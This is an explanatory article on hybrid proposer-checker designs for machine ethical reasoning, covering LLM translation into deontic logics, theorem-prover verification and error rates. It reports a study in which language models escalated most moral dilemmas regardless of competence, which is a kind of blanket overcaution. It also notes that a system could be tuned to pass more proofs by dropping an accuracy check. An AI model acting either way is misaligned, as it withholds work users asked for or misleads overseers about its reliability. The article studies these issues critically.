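# Hybrid Proposer-Checker Architectures for Machine Ethical Reasoning

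## Dividing moral reasoning between a proposer and a checker

Machine ethics research tries to give computers and robots some capacity for moral decisions. One family of designs divides this work between two components, a proposer and a checker. The proposer produces a candidate, which may be a moral verdict (that an act is wrong, permitted or required), a justification for a verdict, or an action. The checker then accepts, rejects or scores the candidate before anyone relies on it. Today the proposer is usually a large language model. The checker can be a theorem prover, a constraint solver, a set of formal norms, a second language model or a person.

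A medical case makes the arrangement easier to follow. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, collected 103 short arguments to study how ethical reasoning is built, 47 of them with patterns typical of bioethics. In one, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. Two principles come with the story: you should respect others' autonomy, and promoting others' wellbeing is good. They seem to conflict. The proposed verdict is that you ought to give the treatment, and the justification runs as follows:

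1. Respect for autonomy would normally make the refusal a reason not to treat.
2. The life-saving benefit is a reason to treat.
3. The patient was not mentally competent when refusing, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision.
4. The reason not to treat therefore drops out, and the reason to treat remains.

Nothing here ranks life above autonomy. If the patient had been lucid, step 3 would be false and the conflict would still be there.

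### From a description to a decision

The proposer receives a description of the situation and a question about it, often with the principles that are supposed to apply. Its output varies between systems. In Farjami and colleagues' experiments, the language model works on the justification. It translates the premises, explanation and verdict into logical formulas, and rewrites the explanation if the theorem prover cannot complete a proof. Other systems propose actions. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI therapist whose patient announces a plan to go to the park and self-harm. One module determines which types of action are permissible, including reporting the risk. Another picks a concrete step, such as dialling a number. A component called the Guard then checks whether that step belongs to a permitted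 type, and can block the call if the number is not an emergency number.

What makes the second component a checker, and not just more processing, is partly its separation from the proposer and its authority over it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to automating programming work, states that whoever produces the work should not approve it. One reason, according to Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, is that a neural model that verifies its own text inherits the biases that produced the errors. *VReAct* (2026), a design for language-model agents, requires the checker's decision to bind the system, so the proposer cannot treat it as advice.

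A check can also run before the proposer produces anything. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, which drafts damage reports on medical devices, does not call the language model until certain required facts are on file. Lesser mismatches only trigger a warning. A hospital version might withhold the question about the feverish patient from the model until the record contained an assessment of competence.

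The system normally releases a candidate that the checker accepts, but designers can handle a rejection in several ways. Farjami and colleagues allow up to three rounds in which the model receives the failed proof step and revises the explanation. The Guard in GRACE may request a new decision or suggest an alternative. A system may also abstain. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a study of legal and medical reasoning, recommends that applications show when they have abstained and keep fallback answers separate from checked ones. Otherwise, a user cannot tell whether a verdict passed the check or was produced after checking failed.

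The remaining option is to refer the case to a person. In GRACE, a human user, an expert committee or some other recognised source of norms acts as "Moral Advisor" and has the final say. Referral can leave the proposer and checker with almost nothing to decide if it is used too often. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, and let them either decide or escalate. They escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. The paper interprets this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. That may be right, but the rates barely changed with how well a model was doing, which suggests the models were reacting to the topic as a whole more than judging which cases were hard. When the researchers withheld a hint, the prediction accuracy of one model, Mixtral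 8x7B, fell from 65.1% to 39.5%, while its escalation rate fell slightly, from 96.5% to 93.5%.

### Why designers split the work

The idea grew out of an older distinction between ways of building a moral machine. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach named top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in the subtitle of *Artificial morality* (2005). Wallach explains the terms in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007). A top-down design starts from an ethical theory or code, such as utilitarianism or Asimov's laws of robotics, and uses it to govern how the system evaluates actions. A bottom-up design starts from learning or simulated evolution, in which the machine tries out courses of action and receives rewards for praiseworthy ones, without rules written in advance.

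People can read explicit rules and argue about them, but the rules cover only what their designers thought of. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) calls this "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. For example, the rule "never treat a patient who refuses" would let a patient die if fever had confused them into refusing treatment. An exception for confused patients fixes that case, but it would also override the wishes of a confused patient who refused the same treatment in writing last week, while lucid.

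Learned models handle open-ended descriptions much better, and language models have greatly increased this advantage since 2006. However, the grounds for their decisions are encoded in the network's weights. Jahn and colleagues note that, as a result, outsiders cannot see why the system decided as it did, affected people have nothing specific to contest, and norms that are only implicit in the network tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. The models' judgments also vary. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models endorse fairness when asked what is morally right, but treat people's behaviour as driven by loyalty when asked what people would do. Some of this variation is reasonable because the questions differ. But the paper also concludes that the models' moral reasoning depends heavily on the situation, which makes it harder to rely on them for a single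 answer.

*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, includes a more radical objection to learning alone. Two of its four co-authors, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, argue that learning alone cannot automate ethics even in principle. They say that ethical principles are declarative statements, such as "premeditated murder is morally wrong", that someone must apply to circumstances absent from any past data, and that statistical learning has no way to express such statements. This seems too strong, because language models are products of statistical learning, and they do state principles and apply them to new cases, if unreliably. A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Showing that a system is unfair requires saying what fairness is, so the process needs an explicit standard somewhere, and a checker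 is a natural place to keep it.

In the same paper, Vivek Nallur draws nearly the opposite lesson and wants machines that can switch between methods of reasoning and occasionally break a rule to benefit the people affected, guided by those people's preferences. A checker with fixed norms would block these rule-breaking actions.

By 2009, Wallach was arguing in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that designers would have to combine the approaches. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) make the same case for current systems in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. They arrange methods on a continuum from hard-coded rules to fully learned behaviour, place training language models on human feedback at the learned end, and argue for more work on the methods in between.

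"Hybrid" and "proposer-checker" describe different properties of a system. *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, treats virtues as a hybrid because designers can describe them explicitly while the machine acquires them through learning, a design that needs no checker. A language model that grades another language model is a proposer-checker system, but both of its parts are learned. Explicit standards also take work to write, and *Principles2Plan* (2025) notes that hybrids typically still need people to encode rules or examples by hand. It proposes that a language model draft case-specific rules from broad principles, which a user then refines. This saves work, but it means that a learned model helps write the standard.

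There is a simple statistical argument for splitting as well. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) considers a generator that proposes a good action with probability $p_G$ and a verifier that classifies any action correctly with probability $p_V$, and shows that selection by the verifier raises expected quality whenever $p_V > 0.5$. For a single proposal, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

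$$\frac{p_G\,p_V}{p_G\,p_V + (1-p_G)(1-p_V)}$$

Suppose a poor proposer with $p_G = 0.2$ is paired with a good checker with $p_V = 0.9$. Out of 100 proposals, 20 are good and 80 are bad. The checker passes 18 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, so 69% of the proposals that pass are good, up from 20%. It rejects the other 74, including 2 good ones. This calculation assumes that the checker is equally accurate on good and bad proposals, which fails if the checker tends to miss the mistakes the proposer tends to make.

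### Four questions a checker can ask

Automated checkers differ most in the question they put to a proposal. The fever case shows how far apart the questions are.

| Question | What the checker compares the proposal with | A possible rejection in the fever case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The stated premises and the rules of a logic | No premise leads from "a reason to treat remains" to "you ought to treat" |
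| Do the judgments fit together? | Other verdicts and principles that the system accepts | The system upheld the refusal of another patient who was just as confused |
| Is the action permitted? | Formal norms or a list of permitted action types | The proposed step includes restraining the patient, which the norms forbid |
| Is the argument good? | A rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or a judge model's own sense of quality | The argument never considers whether the confusion might lift in time to ask again |

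A theorem prover checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises by searching for a step-by-step derivation. A constraint solver can test whether judgments fit together by looking for the set of judgments that best satisfies rules such as "treat like cases alike". Researchers have built a layer of this general kind around Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowd judgments. The aim resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments until they agree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) names this as the goal of hybrid methods generally. Components like the Guard in GRACE check whether an action is permitted. Whether an argument is good is the least precise of the four questions, and it is usually checked by a judge model, a language model that scores the proposer's work.

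*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks checks by strength, with deterministic tests at the top and a rubric-scoring model well below them. It puts a human checkpoint last and classes it as supervision rather than a check. This ranking makes sense for software, where a test can often determine whether the program works, but it transfers badly to ethics. Machines are most exact at checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which people seldom disagree about in medical cases. They disagree about whether the patient is competent and how much that matters, and a person may be the only checker entitled to judge those questions.

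### Errors, and what "valid" means

A checker can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals it rejects. Both rates depend on the reference standard, which is the set of human verdicts, rules or criteria that researchers treat as correct when they score the system. In ethics, people may dispute that standard.

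In *MemeEconomy* (2026), for example, simulated AI agents choose memes in online forums that reward them with points, and some of the choices are harmful. A language model acting as checker sees the agent's recorded beliefs, desires and intentions, the image and the forum's rules, then passes or blocks the choice. GPT-5.1 caught a third of the harmful choices, and a third of its blocks were wrong. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash each caught half, but 57% and 50% of their blocks, respectively, were wrong. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these results are weak evidence of what the best checker could do now.

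The share of blocks that are wrong is easy to confuse with the false rejection rate, which is the share of harmless choices that are blocked. Suppose 6 of 100 choices are harmful. GPT-5.1's figures would then mean 2 harmful choices caught, 4 missed and 1 harmless choice blocked. One of the 3 blocks would be wrong, but the false rejection rate would be 1 in 94, or about 1%. If 6 of 12 choices were harmful, the same figures would give a false rejection rate of 1 in 6, or about 17%.

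Another problem is that checkers that test logic certify only validity, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The premises may still be false. For example, the argument "No refusal by a patient with a fever counts. This patient has a fever. So this patient's refusal does not count" is valid, but its first premise would deny anyone with mild flu the right to refuse treatment. A checker can also reject an argument whose conclusion is widely accepted. Many people would accept that the confused patient should get the treatment, but the four steps quoted earlier do not strictly entail it, so Farjami and colleagues' prover returned the explanation for repair. Such a rejection correctly identifies a gap in the argument but does not settle whether the conclusion is right.

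*VReAct* points out that deterministic checks pass any errors their tests do not express. A prover therefore misses errors in the facts it is given. *CPUNeSy* warns that a model can misread a clinical note and still draw an inference that passes verification. If the note says "mild fever, alert" and the proposer records severe confusion, the proof can still succeed, and a competent patient gets a treatment they had the right to refuse.

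## Checking whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises

A theorem prover requires formulas as input, so recent systems first use a language model to translate the argument from English. The result of the check depends heavily on this translation and on which logic supplies the rules of inference.

### Logic-Explainer

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built an early system of this kind, called Logic-Explainer. It receives a short statement describing an act that people judge to be wrong, such as "I crushed the frog". It has to work out which of six norms the act violates (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty) and supply facts that lead from the statement to the violation. One round goes as follows:

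1. A parser labels the semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom. The agent is "I", the action is "crushed", and the thing acted on is "the frog".
2. GPT-3.5 reads these labels along with a list of ways to violate each norm. It writes some facts ("Crush is compression. Compression is a pushing force. Frogs are animals") and guesses which norm the act violates, here care.
3. GPT-3.5 translates the facts into rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction.
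4. A solver called NLProlog tries to prove each possible violation from the rules and returns the proof with the best score.
5. If the solver's violation matches the model's guess, the system counts the explanation as valid and removes any facts that the proof did not use.
6. If the two differ, or the solver finds no proof, the system keeps only the facts that appeared in a proof and asks GPT-3.5 for the missing premises. GPT-3.5 then makes a new guess from the expanded explanation, and another round begins.

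For the frog, the solver works with these rules, in which ":-" means "if":

```
compression(X) :- crush(X).
pushing_force(X) :- compression(X).
animal(X) :- frog(X).
violate_care_physical(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
```

The first three come from the model's facts. The last is part of the moral knowledge that the designers supplied, and it makes physical harm to an animal a violation of care. The solver works backwards from that violation, which requires an animal and physical harm. The frog is an animal, but no rule has physical harm as its conclusion, so in ordinary Prolog the proof would fail here.

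NLProlog then compares the names of predicates. It represents each name as a list of numbers derived from how the words occur in text, and accepts two names as a match if their similarity is at least 0.5. "Physical harm" scores 0.672 against "crush", 0.776 against "compression" and 0.823 against "pushing force". The solver takes the highest score, so it treats the pushing force as the harm and traces it back through compression to crushing, which completes the proof that the act violates care.

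This tolerance is useful because a language model rarely produces the exact term used in a rule. But the proof never establishes that crushing hurts the frog. Nudging a frog off a busy road also applies a pushing force, which would match "physical harm" with the same score of 0.823.

A published proof about someone who took their parents' credit cards without permission has a similar flaw. One step goes from "their credit cards" to "lifting credit card without permission" because the two names have a similarity score of 0.81, so the step would succeed even if nobody had taken the cards. The solver multiplies the similarity scores along the proof to get about 0.596 × 0.812 × 0.726 × 0.842 = 0.296. The proof passes easily because the threshold for a whole proof is 0.13.

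Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. Three people had labelled the violated norms.

| Measure | Easy, before revision | Easy, after three rounds | Hard, before revision | Hard, after three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations counted as valid | 40.4% | 65.1% | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Valid explanations containing unused facts | 86.6% | 4.6% | 78.3% | 6.2% |
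| Score for identifying the violated norm (F1) | 52.8 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.6 |

The share of valid explanations rose by more than 23 percentage points on both easy and hard statements. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned norms, rose less, by 4.8 points on easy statements and 0.3 on hard ones. Humans scored 85.1 on easy statements and 83.4 on hard ones. Plain chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in words without a solver, scored 54.5 and 54.1, but only 22.9% and 10.3% of its explanations counted as valid.

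The definition of "valid" in this experiment helps explain the gap. It meant that the solver and the model reached the same violation, which could still be the wrong one. The revision procedure also pushes them towards agreement, because GPT-3.5 is given the facts it generated to support its previous guess before it makes a new one. The large gain is therefore evidence that the explanations became more complete and coherent, but only weak evidence that the moral classifications improved.

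Removing unused facts seems a more solid achievement. For the statement "I left from the prison without checking out", the first explanation had no premise connecting the act to disobedience. The second had seven premises, including one about security risks and one about social stigma, and the solver could prove a violation of authority. After another round, only three remained, all about breaking prison rules and defying the people who run the prison. A reader can check three relevant premises much more easily than seven.

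Missing premises were also the main reason explanations failed. In a sample of invalid explanations, human reviewers found that about 82% could have been made valid by adding a plausible premise. When the researchers gave the system the correct violation from the start, the solver verified 247 of the 311 explanations within four rounds, and the researchers completed the rest by hand.

### Why obligation needs its own logic

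Logic-Explainer's rules all have the form "A if B" or "A if B and C". They can classify an act as a violation, but they cannot express that someone may do something, or that a duty no longer applies under some condition. Designers could move to full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if", but it still handles obligation badly.

Suppose we want to translate "you ought to treat the patient" into first-order logic. If the formula states that you treat the patient, then failing to do so contradicts the premises, although people often fail in their duties. If we instead invent a predicate, "treating is obligatory", the word "obligatory" has no built-in meaning in the logic. Farjami and colleagues give the example of a student who is obliged to submit an assignment. It follows that the student is permitted to submit it, but a first-order prover cannot derive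 this unless someone adds a rule connecting obligation to permission.

Deontic logic builds such connections in. It has an operator $O$ for "it is obligatory that", and defines permission and prohibition from it: $Pp$ ("$p$ is permitted") means $\neg O\neg p$, and $Fp$ ("$p$ is forbidden") means $O\neg p$. The standard system, KD, takes its name from two axioms:

$$\text{K: } O(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (Op \rightarrow Oq) \qquad\qquad \text{D: } Op \rightarrow Pp$$

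Under K, if it is obligatory that $p$ implies $q$, and $p$ is obligatory, then $q$ is obligatory. Under D, whatever is obligatory is permitted. Since "permitted" means "not forbidden", no act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

Logicians explain these axioms with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to our world, some worlds are morally acceptable. "It is obligatory that $p$" is true if $p$ holds in all the acceptable worlds, and "it is permitted that $p$" is true if $p$ holds in at least one. D is then the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world, so there is always some way of meeting all your obligations.

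KD also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. *Deontic Logic* describes this as hard to make sense of, since nobody has a duty to ensure that it is either raining or not raining. One reply is to read $O$ as "follows from what the norms require", because logical truths follow from anything. This oddity does little harm in practice, but KD's behaviour when someone breaks a rule is a much more serious problem.

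### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives its four sentences and their most natural translations, where $g$ stands for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells the neighbours he is coming":

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: $Og$
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(g \rightarrow t)$
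3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg g \rightarrow O\neg t$
4. He does not go: $\neg g$

These sentences describe an ordinary situation and seem consistent, but in KD they are contradictory. Axiom K turns sentence 2 into $Og \rightarrow Ot$, which with sentence 1 yields $Ot$, so Jones ought to tell them. Sentences 3 and 4 yield $O\neg t$, so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both obligations.

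Sentence 3 expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has broken or will break another obligation. Duties to apologise, pay a fine or compensate a victim are of this type, so a checker for moral arguments will often have to handle them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* goes through several quick repairs, with a broken promise as its example instead of Jones, and finds problems with each. Giving up axiom D removes the contradiction, but Jones still ought both to tell and not to tell. In any logic of this family, everything is then obligatory. This is because the two obligations can both hold only if there are no acceptable worlds, and any statement holds in every member of an empty set.

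We could instead rewrite sentence 2 as $g \rightarrow Ot$, but it would no longer add information, because it would follow from sentence 4 alone. Classical logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. Rewriting sentence 3 as $O(\neg g \rightarrow \neg t)$ would also make it redundant, because it would follow from sentence 1.

Conditional deontic logics treat "if $p$, then it ought to be that $q$" as a single unit, written $O(q/p)$, instead of assembling it from "if" and "ought". Bengt Hansson proposed an early version in 1969, in which worlds are ranked from better to worse and $O(q/p)$ is true when $q$ holds in all the best worlds where $p$ holds.

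To apply this to Jones, we can rank four possibilities from best to worst: he goes and tells them; he goes without telling them; he stays home and says nothing; he stays home after saying he would come. He goes in the best of the four, so he ought to go. Of the two where he goes, the better is the one where he tells them, so he ought to tell them if he goes. Of the two where he stays home, the better is the one where he says nothing, so he ought to say nothing if he stays home. All three obligations are true together, even if Jones stays home.

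Jones is not going, so intuitively he ought to say nothing. This inference, from $p$ and $O(q/p)$ to $Oq$, is called factual detachment. Hansson's logic does not allow it, because the best world overall is still one where Jones goes and tells them, even if he in fact stays home.

Adding unrestricted factual detachment to the logic would permit the inference, but it would also create implausible obligations. Under the rule that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, the fact that he is going to kill her would give him an obligation to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. One compromise permits detachment only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that this helps, but concludes that the problem still lacks a convincing solution.

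José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a more elaborate system along these lines, with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. Suppose you promised to meet a friend on Friday and have decided not to. In their logic, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The two obligations carry different operators, so they do not contradict each other.

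The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. If both should, their guidance is incompatible. I would not add anything to the logic to answer this, because a designer only has to decide which operator the system's verdicts use.

### Many logics in one prover

Since no deontic logic is clearly best, researchers want to try several on the same argument, but writing a new prover for each would take a lot of work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a method that avoids this by defining each logic inside higher-order logic, which is more expressive. Existing provers for higher-order logic, such as Isabelle/HOL, can then handle all of them.

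The method treats a moral statement as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. Operators like "obligatory" become definitions. For KD, the definition is

$$O\varphi \;:=\; \lambda w.\; \forall v\,(R\,w\,v \rightarrow \varphi\,v)$$

Here $R\,w\,v$ means that $v$ is acceptable from the standpoint of $w$, and $\lambda w$ marks $w$ as the function's input. As before, $O\varphi$ is true at $w$ if $\varphi$ holds in every world acceptable from $w$. Axiom D follows if we also assume that every world has at least one acceptable alternative.

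To switch to a conditional logic, the designer replaces the definition. For system E, a logic from Lennart Åqvist that follows Hansson's idea, it becomes

$$O(\psi/\varphi) \;:=\; \lambda w.\; \forall v\,\big[\big(\varphi\,v \wedge \forall u\,(\varphi\,u \rightarrow v \succeq u)\big) \rightarrow \psi\,v\big]$$

where $v \succeq u$ means that $v$ is at least as good as $u$. The part in round brackets picks out the best worlds where $\varphi$ holds, and the rest requires $\psi$ to hold in all of them. The complete definition of system E takes about 30 lines of code. Benzmüller and colleagues also cite a proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, so the detour through the more expressive logic does not change what counts as a correct inference.

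They use European data protection law to show why the choice matters. A company must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Suppose a contract also obliges it to keep data it has processed lawfully, and it has processed some of Peter's data unlawfully. This example has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle. In KD, the prover found a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The researchers then asked it whether there was an obligation to kill Mary, another person named in the example, and it found a proof that there was.

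Both results are correct applications of KD. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a verdict whenever it finds a proof would have accepted the duty to kill Mary. System E does not derive the contradiction from the same rules, so it does not derive that duty either.

### Comparing four logics

Farjami and colleagues used LogiKEy to find out which logic works best when a language model does the translating. They tested their 103 arguments in first-order logic, KD, system E and the logic of Carmo and Jones, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 as the language models. A case counted as a success if the prover verified the explanation, either immediately or within three rounds of revision. The system also checked that the premises did not contradict each other, because a proof from contradictory premises would be meaningless.

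| Logic | Success, all 103 cases (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Success, 47 bioethics cases (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Syntax errors (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order logic | 39.8% / 42.7% | 12.8% / 14.9% | 2.9% / 3.9% |
| KD | 77.7% / 76.7% | 76.6% / 68.1% | 1.9% / 7.8% |
| System E | 51.5% / 60.2% | 38.3% / 53.2% | 12.6% / 16.5% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% / 61.2% | 83.0% / 66.0% | 5.8% / 19.4% |

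KD with GPT-4o verified the most cases overall, 80 of 103 (77.67%). Carmo and Jones's logic with the same model verified 77, but did slightly better than KD on bioethics, 39 cases to 36. These differences are too small to show which logic is better. The gap between KD and first-order logic is large and appears with both models.

The models also made more syntax errors in the two conditional logics, writing formulas that Isabelle could not process. DeepSeek's syntax error rate reached 19.4% in Carmo and Jones's logic, compared with 7.8% in KD. A richer language gives a model more ways to write a malformed formula. GPT-4o made far fewer syntax errors in Carmo and Jones's logic, so the error rate also depends partly on the model. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors.

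KD's advantage over first-order logic may come partly from its cruder translation. In KD, the prompt told the model to represent each action with a single letter, so "you stop the car" became $p$. In first-order logic, the model had to break sentences into events, agents and objects, and all of these had to match for a proof to succeed. The cruder translation does not explain the whole advantage, because first-order logic did better on the ten common-sense cases (80% against 50% with GPT-4o), where the inference depends on recognising that two phrases mean the same thing. But the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an obligation operator from the benefit of having fewer details to match.

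A success also does not mean the original argument was valid, because in many cases the model had rewritten the explanation until the prover accepted it. Farjami and colleagues did not test whether people would find the rewritten versions natural.

### The feverish patient in formal terms

Whether an explanation passes the check can depend on which logic it is rewritten in. In the case of the confused patient who refuses life-saving treatment, only Carmo and Jones's logic produced an explanation that the prover verified. KD, the best logic overall, failed, as did first-order logic and system E.

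The central step in the argument is an undercut. The patient was not competent, so the refusal does not count as a reason at all. If the refusal were outweighed instead, it would still count as a reason, but something else would count for more.

Let $r$ stand for "the patient refuses", $c$ for "the patient is competent" and $t$ for "you give the treatment". A simple translation into KD would be:

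- If the patient refuses, you ought not to treat: $r \rightarrow O\neg t$
- If the patient refuses and is not competent, you ought to treat: $(r \wedge \neg c) \rightarrow Ot$
- The patient refuses and is not competent: $r \wedge \neg c$

These premises are contradictory. The first formula allows no exceptions, so it applies even when the patient who refuses is incompetent. The prover therefore derives both $O\neg t$ and $Ot$, which axiom D rules out.

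GPT-4o avoided this problem by representing "the refusal is a reason not to treat" as a single letter, with no obligation operator inside it. The premises were then consistent, but nothing linked the reasons to what you ought to do. GPT-4o therefore added a premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the opposing reason is undercut. The first of these conditions is new, and nothing in the original explanation had established it.

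Conditional obligations fit the case better. In system E, we can write $O(\neg t/r)$ for the general rule about refusals and $O(t/r \wedge \neg c)$ for the exception. To see that they are compatible, take only situations in which the patient refuses, and rank them as follows:

1. The patient is competent and you do not treat.
2. The patient is not competent and you treat.
3. The patient is competent and you treat.
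4. The patient is not competent and you do not treat.

The general rule holds because the best situation overall is one without treatment. Among situations where the patient is not competent, the best is one with treatment, so the exception holds too. Learning that the patient is not competent changes which situations are relevant and therefore the verdict, which is quite close to how an undercut works.

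The detachment problem then returns. We want the unconditional verdict "you ought to give the treatment", but under this ranking the unconditional obligation is still not to treat, because the best situation overall is the one with the competent patient. The logic needs some way to take the patient's incompetence as settled. In the experiment, system E had a more basic problem because the model first expressed the reasons as conditional obligations, but during revision replaced them with unanalysed statements that had no logical connection to the verdict.

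Carmo and Jones's logic has a detachment rule. Roughly, if $O(B/A)$ holds, $A$ is fixed, and both $B$ and its opposite are still possible, then $B$ is actually obligatory. GPT-4o translated both reasons as conditional obligations. It then added a premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing through life-saving treatment "takes precedence". The formal version of this premise makes treatment obligatory when a refusal is not autonomous. Since the patient's refusal was not autonomous, the prover could derive an unconditional obligation to treat.

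The verdict is the same as in the original argument, but the reasoning has changed. Saying that one obligation takes precedence suggests that the other still exists but is outweighed, whereas the original argument gave the refusal no weight. The difference would matter for a treatment with only a small benefit. The original reasoning would still give the refusal no weight, but under the new reasoning the refusal might outweigh the benefit. The added premise would not settle that case because it covers only life-saving treatment.

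Farjami and colleagues regard this as a sign that language models can use a logic for more than it was designed to express, since the logic has no operator for reasons or undercuts. That is a fair description, but it also means that the prover verified a related but different argument, with a premise that GPT-4o had added to complete the proof.

### How translation goes wrong

Every result so far assumes that the formulas mean the same as the sentences. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this assumption fails and how to repair the failures. Its system, Faithful-Refiner, is the one that Farjami and colleagues later extended to several logics. Quan and colleagues tested it on 100 arguments from each of three datasets, which covered image descriptions and school science, so the error rates may not carry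 over to ethics. The same kinds of error should still occur, because moral arguments use the same quantifiers, conditions and negations.

The easiest errors to handle are those that stop the prover from running, such as a missing bracket or a variable of the wrong type. Isabelle reports these errors, and the system gives the language model up to five attempts to correct them. This step was one of the most important. Without it, GPT-4o's success rate on WorldTree, the hardest dataset, fell from 56% to 24%.

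Contradictory premises are more dangerous because the prover runs normally and finds a proof. Faithful-Refiner tests for them by replacing the conclusion with "False". If the prover can derive that, the premises contradict each other, and the model has to revise them. Failing to find such a proof suggests that the premises are consistent but doesn't establish it, since the search might have missed one. LogiKEy adds a test that uses a program called a model finder to look for a concrete situation in which all the premises are true. If it finds one, the premises are consistent.

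In ethics this test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the premises accurately describe a doctor who has promised to be with two dying patients in different places at the same time. The doctor is obliged to be with the first patient, and also obliged not to be, because she must be with the second. These obligations are contradictory in KD, so the system would prompt the model to correct its premises, and the obvious correction is to delete one of the promises. A designer who wants the checker to recognise real dilemmas needs a logic that permits conflicting obligations.

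Other errors change the meaning without causing any visible problem:

- **Lost details.** A translation of "The boy is inside of the building" left out the building. In the fever case, losing the words "when competent" would turn a rule about competent refusals into one about all refusals.
- **Altered predicates.** Llama 3.1, in particular, tended to invent predicates that had no basis in the sentence. A model might also write "confused" in one formula and "not competent" in another, so that the prover cannot connect them.
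- **Wrong quantifiers.** A model may turn a claim about some animals into one about all of them. Likewise, "fever can impair competence" might become "everyone with a fever lacks competence".
- **Reversed conditions.** The prompt that taught GPT-3.5 to translate for Logic-Explainer contains an example. It renders "Crush is compression" as a rule that anything which is compression is crushing, so a firm handshake would count.

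Quan and colleagues measured lost and altered content by turning the formulas back into simple English with a fixed set of rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. Scores closer to 1 mean the two are more similar in meaning. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60 on the three datasets, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for its predecessor, Explanation-Refiner. Much of the improvement came from asking the model to identify the subject, verb and object of each sentence before translating it.

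However, the measure penalizes errors only lightly. The correct translation of the sentence about the boy scored 0.93, and the one that left out the building still scored 0.81. In a moral argument, a missing "not" or "unless" could reverse the verdict while leaving most of the words in place, so a high average is little evidence that any particular translation is reliable.

The researchers also examined samples of 100 translated arguments by hand and counted errors in variables, implications and quantifiers. The prover can detect only the variable errors. To reduce quantifier errors, Faithful-Refiner prompts the language model to check each quantifier against world knowledge, so that it re-examines a formula stating, for example, that all animals are mammals.

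When the researchers removed this step, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on the QASC science questions rose from 90% to 93%, but 35% of the sampled translations now contained quantifier errors. An overgeneralised premise is stronger than the original sentence supports, which makes conclusions easier to prove. A designer who tuned the system for the number of successful proofs would therefore have had a reason to remove the step that made the translations more accurate.

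Better feedback also helped the system repair gaps in the arguments themselves. After a failed proof, Faithful-Refiner has the model list the basic claims in the explanation and how they depend on each other. A separate program then works out what else follows. For example, it combines "if it rains, the grass is wet" with "if the grass is wet, the children cannot play outside" to derive "if it rains, the children cannot play outside". The model uses these links to write a proof in small steps, and the prover identifies the step that fails. In one case, the proof succeeded after the model added the missing fact that a virus's envelope is a kind of coating.

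With DeepSeek-V3, up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of verified explanations from 41% to 95% on the image descriptions, from 17% to 90% on QASC and from 7% to 73% on WorldTree. Explanation-Refiner reached 69%, 38% and 31% with the same model. When GPT-4o received feedback that a proof had failed but not where it failed, its success rate on WorldTree dropped from 56% to 17%.

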